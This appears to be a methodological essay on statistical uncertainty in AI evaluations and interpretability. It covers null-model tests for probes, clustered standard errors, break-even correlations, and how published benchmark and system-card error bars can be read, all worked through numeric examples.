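In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found statistically significant brain activity because they had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It describes a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

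Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but probably not the probe's success. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still detect words like "terrible" even though the network hasn't learned anything about sentiment.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on a null model, a system that lacks the supposed mechanism. The simplest is the same network with random weights. If none of 20 random networks gives as strong a result as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Options that need less compute include randomising one block of the network or shuffling the labels. Each rules out a different explanation. A fully random network is easy to beat, since training changes almost everything about a network.

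Noël tested Manek's probes against a more specific null. Each probe was an average of differences between paired prompts, so Noël reversed the signs of a random selection of them. This kept the prompts and the search for the best layer but removed the probe's meaning. The meaningless probes scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190 and the meaningless probes averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format.

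The null also has to match the finding in other respects, such as circuit size. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, statements about real circuits seemed less stable than statements about random ones, with disagreement rates of 73% and 68%. Large random circuits touch every component, so they all yield the same statement, which lowered the disagreement rate for random circuits. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, statements about real circuits were more stable, with a disagreement rate of 27% compared with 42% for random ones.

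### What clustered errors cannot fix

Researchers who use clustered standard errors still need to test more prompts and models, or limit their claims to the ones they tested. Clustered standard errors also can't show whether a probe detects awareness or the format of a question. Noël found that a classifier that only counts words could separate the 400 test items with an AUROC of 0.993.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts most emphasis on non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because some of the instability may be noise that more data would remove.

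A circuit that stays the same across bootstrap samples may not be the only one that explains the behaviour. Suppose a network has two pathways, each able to perform a task alone. A method that removes unnecessary connections in a fixed order will delete the same pathway every time and keep the other. Every bootstrap sample then gives the same circuit, with an overlap of 1, although the deleted pathway would have explained the behaviour just as well. A researcher can detect this by disabling the surviving pathway in the full network and checking whether the model still performs the task. If it does, an accurate report would list both circuits.

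## Judging a published result from the numbers it gives

Papers and system cards (the reports laboratories publish about new models) usually give an average score and perhaps an error bar, but not the score on each item. Without those item scores, a reader can't calculate a clustered standard error, but can often work out how strongly the data would have to be correlated to overturn the result.

### What to look for first

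1. How many different items are there? Repeated answers don't count. *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) asked 15 models to edit a pay stub, mostly ten times for each of three wordings. Its authors warn that the repetitions add no new financial scenarios and that their intervals ignore scenario diversity.
2. How many sources do the items come from? The size of the largest cluster matters too, because one source can dominate the sample.
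3. What does the error bar treat as one observation? *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) collected 1,000 decisions from a model, but calculated its intervals from five simulated communities per condition, using a t cutoff with four degrees of freedom. The sample size for those intervals is five.
4. Is the bar one standard error or a 95% interval? In the arithmetic benchmark with 100 templates, ±2.8 points is both the naive 95% interval and the clustered standard error, so an unlabelled bar of that size could mean either.
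5. What population is the claim about? *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on 37 reasoning questions. Its best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for chance in the questions, the model's runs and the five people tested, its authors are 95% confident only that GPT-5 is at the 86th percentile or higher.

The population also includes the conditions of the test. If a model's score is still rising with a larger budget, OpenAI advises evaluators to describe the score as "performance under that harness and budget", not as the limit of what the model can do. (A harness is the software that runs the model on the tasks.)

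### The break-even correlation

Suppose a published result is z naive standard errors from the null hypothesis. If the design effect is D, the result is really z/√D standard errors away. It stays significant at the 5% level as long as z/√D is above 1.96, which means that D must be below (z/1.96)². Since D is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for clusters of m items, the condition becomes

ρ < [(z/1.96)² − 1] / (m − 1)

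The right-hand side is the break-even correlation. For z = 3.5 and clusters of ten, (3.5/1.96)² is 3.19, so the break-even correlation is 2.19/9, or about 0.24.

| z | 2 items per cluster | 5 items | 10 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 3.5 | Always significant | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Always significant | Always significant | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Always significant | Always significant | Always significant | 0.51 |

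"Always significant" means that the result would stay significant even at ρ = 1, which is true whenever z is above 1.96√m. With few sources, the reader should use the t cutoff instead of 1.96. For ten sources of ten items each and z = 3.5, this lowers the break-even correlation from 0.24 to 0.15.

If the result is a gap between two models, ρ is the correlation between paired differences within a cluster. Many papers give only a separate standard error for each model, so the reader can calculate only an unpaired z, which ignores the benefit of pairing. If the two models' item scores have equal variances and a correlation of r, the gap remains significant at the 5% level when the design effect of the differences, D, is less than (z/1.96)²/(1 − r). For z = 3.5 and clusters of ten, an r of 0.5 raises the break-even ρ from 0.24 to 0.60.

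### Choosing a plausible range for ρ

The reader can then compare the break-even correlation with values measured on similar data. The closest match has the same kind of cluster, the same metric and a model of similar ability. One measured value isn't enough, because ρ can differ several-fold between benchmarks that look alike.

Suppose a developer's model differs from its advertised accuracy by 3.5 naive standard errors on a benchmark with ten items per source, so the break-even correlation is 0.24:

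- If the sources are code repositories, the result probably holds. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems.
- If the sources are mathematics templates like those in GSM-Symbolic, where one model had a ρ of about 0.74, the result probably doesn't hold.
- If the sources are reading passages, the reader cannot tell. RACE-H has a ρ of about 0.09 and DROP about 0.54, and the break-even correlation lies between them.

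"Cannot tell" is also the right verdict when the published numbers don't include the cluster size or show what counts as one observation in the error bar. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reported ratings for models that built interactive 3D scenes for 55 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,271, with a 95% interval from 1,246 to 1,297, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204, with an interval from 1,176 to 1,232. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 13 and 14 points, so the 67-point gap is about 3.5 times its standard error if we treat the two ratings as independent.

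According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), human graders rate the scenes. If the intervals treat every vote as independent, the break-even correlation is again about 0.24 with ten votes per model on each task, and 0.04 with 50. If the intervals already allow for correlation within tasks, no such correction is needed. A reader can't tell from the ratings, intervals and number of tasks which of these cases applies.

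### A comparison from a 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives unusually useful details about Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over ten trials per task (660 in total). An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 52.3% over 15 trials per task (990 in total). The card states that "the standard error is ±1.6-2 points for every model".

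Anthropic doesn't say what counts as one observation, but a reader can infer it by calculating the standard error under each possibility. If all trials were independent, the standard error would be √(0.609 × 0.391/660), or 1.9 points, for Mythos 5.1 and 1.6 points for Opus 5, which matches the published range. If each task were one all-or-nothing observation, both standard errors would be about 6 points. Anthropic therefore seems to have counted every trial as independent.

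That would be correct for new tasks only if ρ were close to zero, that is, if the model found every task about equally hard. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a similar 70-task benchmark in the same card, ρ does not appear to be close to zero. The standard errors there are 3.5 to 4.5 points, even though the numbers of trials are similar. Anthropic explains that, for two thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so "most of the uncertainty comes from tasks rather than run-to-run variance".

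Treating every trial as independent would have given standard errors of only 1.6 to 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. The published standard errors imply a ρ of about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on which figure belongs to which model. According to the card, the errors are larger because of the science tasks, but much of the difference probably comes from a different method of calculation. If ρ on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were just 0.2, its standard errors would be above 3 points.

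The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is 8.6 points, with a naive standard error of √(1.9² + 1.6²), or 2.5 points, so z is about 3.5. Without pairing, the break-even correlation is about 0.19, below the whole range from Terminal-Bench-Science. But the models attempted the same tasks, so pairing should remove some of the uncertainty. How much depends on how strongly the models' success rates are correlated across tasks. With ρ = 0.5 for each model:

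| Claim | Correlation of success rates | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 is better on these 66 tasks | Doesn't matter | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Mythos 5.1 is better on tasks of this kind | 0.3 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mythos 5.1 is better on tasks of this kind | 0.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Mythos 5.1 is better on tasks of this kind | 0.7 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 is better on tasks of this kind | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

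The claim about these 66 tasks is safe, and the naive standard error understates the evidence for it. For the broader claim, the correlation has to be at least 0.56 for the gap to be significant. In 2024, Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. Success rates averaged over ten or more trials should be more strongly correlated than single answers, because averaging removes much of the luck, so the gap may well be significant. But we can't tell from the published numbers. We would need each model's success rate on each task.

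### How often papers and laboratories report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review didn't separately count papers that accounted for clustering, but their share can't be higher than 16.0%.

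The review also suggests that related items are common. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the papers took items from existing benchmarks and 47.5% used synthetic examples to enlarge a benchmark. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any part of the benchmark. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the share reported as 16% is unlikely to be a majority.

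These problems are older than the current generation of models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites a 2018 survey that found language processing researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, and a 2020 study that found many standard test sets were too small to detect the improvements papers claimed. The abstract of *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that the necessary tools now exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

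AI developers often don't explain what the error bars on their charts mean. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looked informally at recent charts from developers and found that most of the error bars showed one standard error, often without a clear label. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the bars were labelled only as a "range". METR's time horizons were the only example Arawjo found with 95% intervals.

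One of Arawjo's examples is an Anthropic chart labeled "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo asks whether the bars show a clustered standard error or a confidence interval. Read literally, the label means that Anthropic kept the problems fixed and resampled only the answers to each one. The bars would then support a claim about those problems only.

The September system card reports uncertainty in several ways. Its main table of capabilities has no error bars, the Terminal-Bench sections give standard errors, and a chart of the model's apparent welfare is "shown with 95% bootstrap CI". The scores in that chart are averages over about 4,150 simulated investigations per model, two from each starting scenario. The caption doesn't specify whether the bootstrap resampled investigations or scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the design effect with two investigations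 per scenario can't exceed 2, so the intervals are at most 1.41 times too narrow.

In 2024, Anthropic recommended clustering related questions and reporting the paired differences between models, along with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. The Terminal-Bench sections give a standard error for each model but none of these paired figures.

### When caution goes too far

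A reader who knows about clustering can also reject good results, for example by treating fixed categories as clusters. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, reports an overall score of 61.0% for GPT-5.4, with a 95% interval of about ±3.9 points. The interval comes from resampling examples within each task, which treats the tasks as strata. GPT-5.4's scores in the benchmark's four broad categories range from 44% to 75%. Treating those categories as four clusters would give an interval of about ±22 points, which would be appropriate only for a claim about categories outside the benchmark.

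Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their 95% intervals just touch, the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the gap is only 1.41 times that of one score, so z is 2.77 and the p-value is about 0.006. Bars of one standard error, by contrast, can be separate even when the difference isn't statistically significant. When those bars just touch, z is 1.41 and the p-value is 0.16.

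Overlap between two models' intervals can be even less informative when the models are tested on the same items. *PaperCritic* (2026) tests how well models find soundness problems in research papers. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of real problems a model finds with the share of its criticisms that are right. On 100 papers, the PaperCritic model scored 45.1 (95% interval 39.2 to 50.8) and Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1 (34.1 to 44.1). These intervals overlap by almost five points, but the interval for the paired difference, 0.3 to 11.8, excludes zero.

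The evidence is still weak, since the interval barely excludes zero and isn't adjusted for comparing several models. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost as large, at 5.8 points, but that interval runs from −0.8 to 12.6. DeepSeek and Opus 5 scored only 0.2 points apart, which is too close to conclude that DeepSeek did meaningfully better.

A large effect can be convincing even when the effective sample is small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. Fable 5.1's 700 trials carry about as much information as 120 to 200 independent ones. But even if both models had the largest published standard error, 4.5 points, and pairing the results did not reduce the uncertainty, the gap of 23.6 points would be 3.7 standard errors. Its 95% interval would run from about 11 to 36 points, so Fable 5.1 is clearly better, at least on tasks like these, though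 the size of its lead is uncertain.

*QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, has only 60 problems in which a model must write a working trading strategy. Some models never produced code that ran, while others succeeded more than half the time. Even if the 60 problems provided only as much information as ten independent ones, comparing zero successes out of ten with five out of ten would give a p-value of 0.03 by Fisher's exact test.

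### What to report

A paper or system card could prevent most of these uncertainties by including:

- the number of items, the number of sources, the size of the largest cluster and the number of answers per item;
- the population the claim covers, and which conditions the analysis holds fixed;
- a label on every error bar that gives its type (one standard error or a 95% interval) and the unit that counts as one observation;
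- ρ for each main score and, when comparing models, ρ for the paired differences;
- the paired difference between models, with a clustered 95% interval;
- the score from every run on every item, with a column of cluster labels.

If the questions have to stay secret, a laboratory can replace the names of items and sources with arbitrary numbers. Other researchers can still use those numbers to calculate the clustered and paired standard errors.
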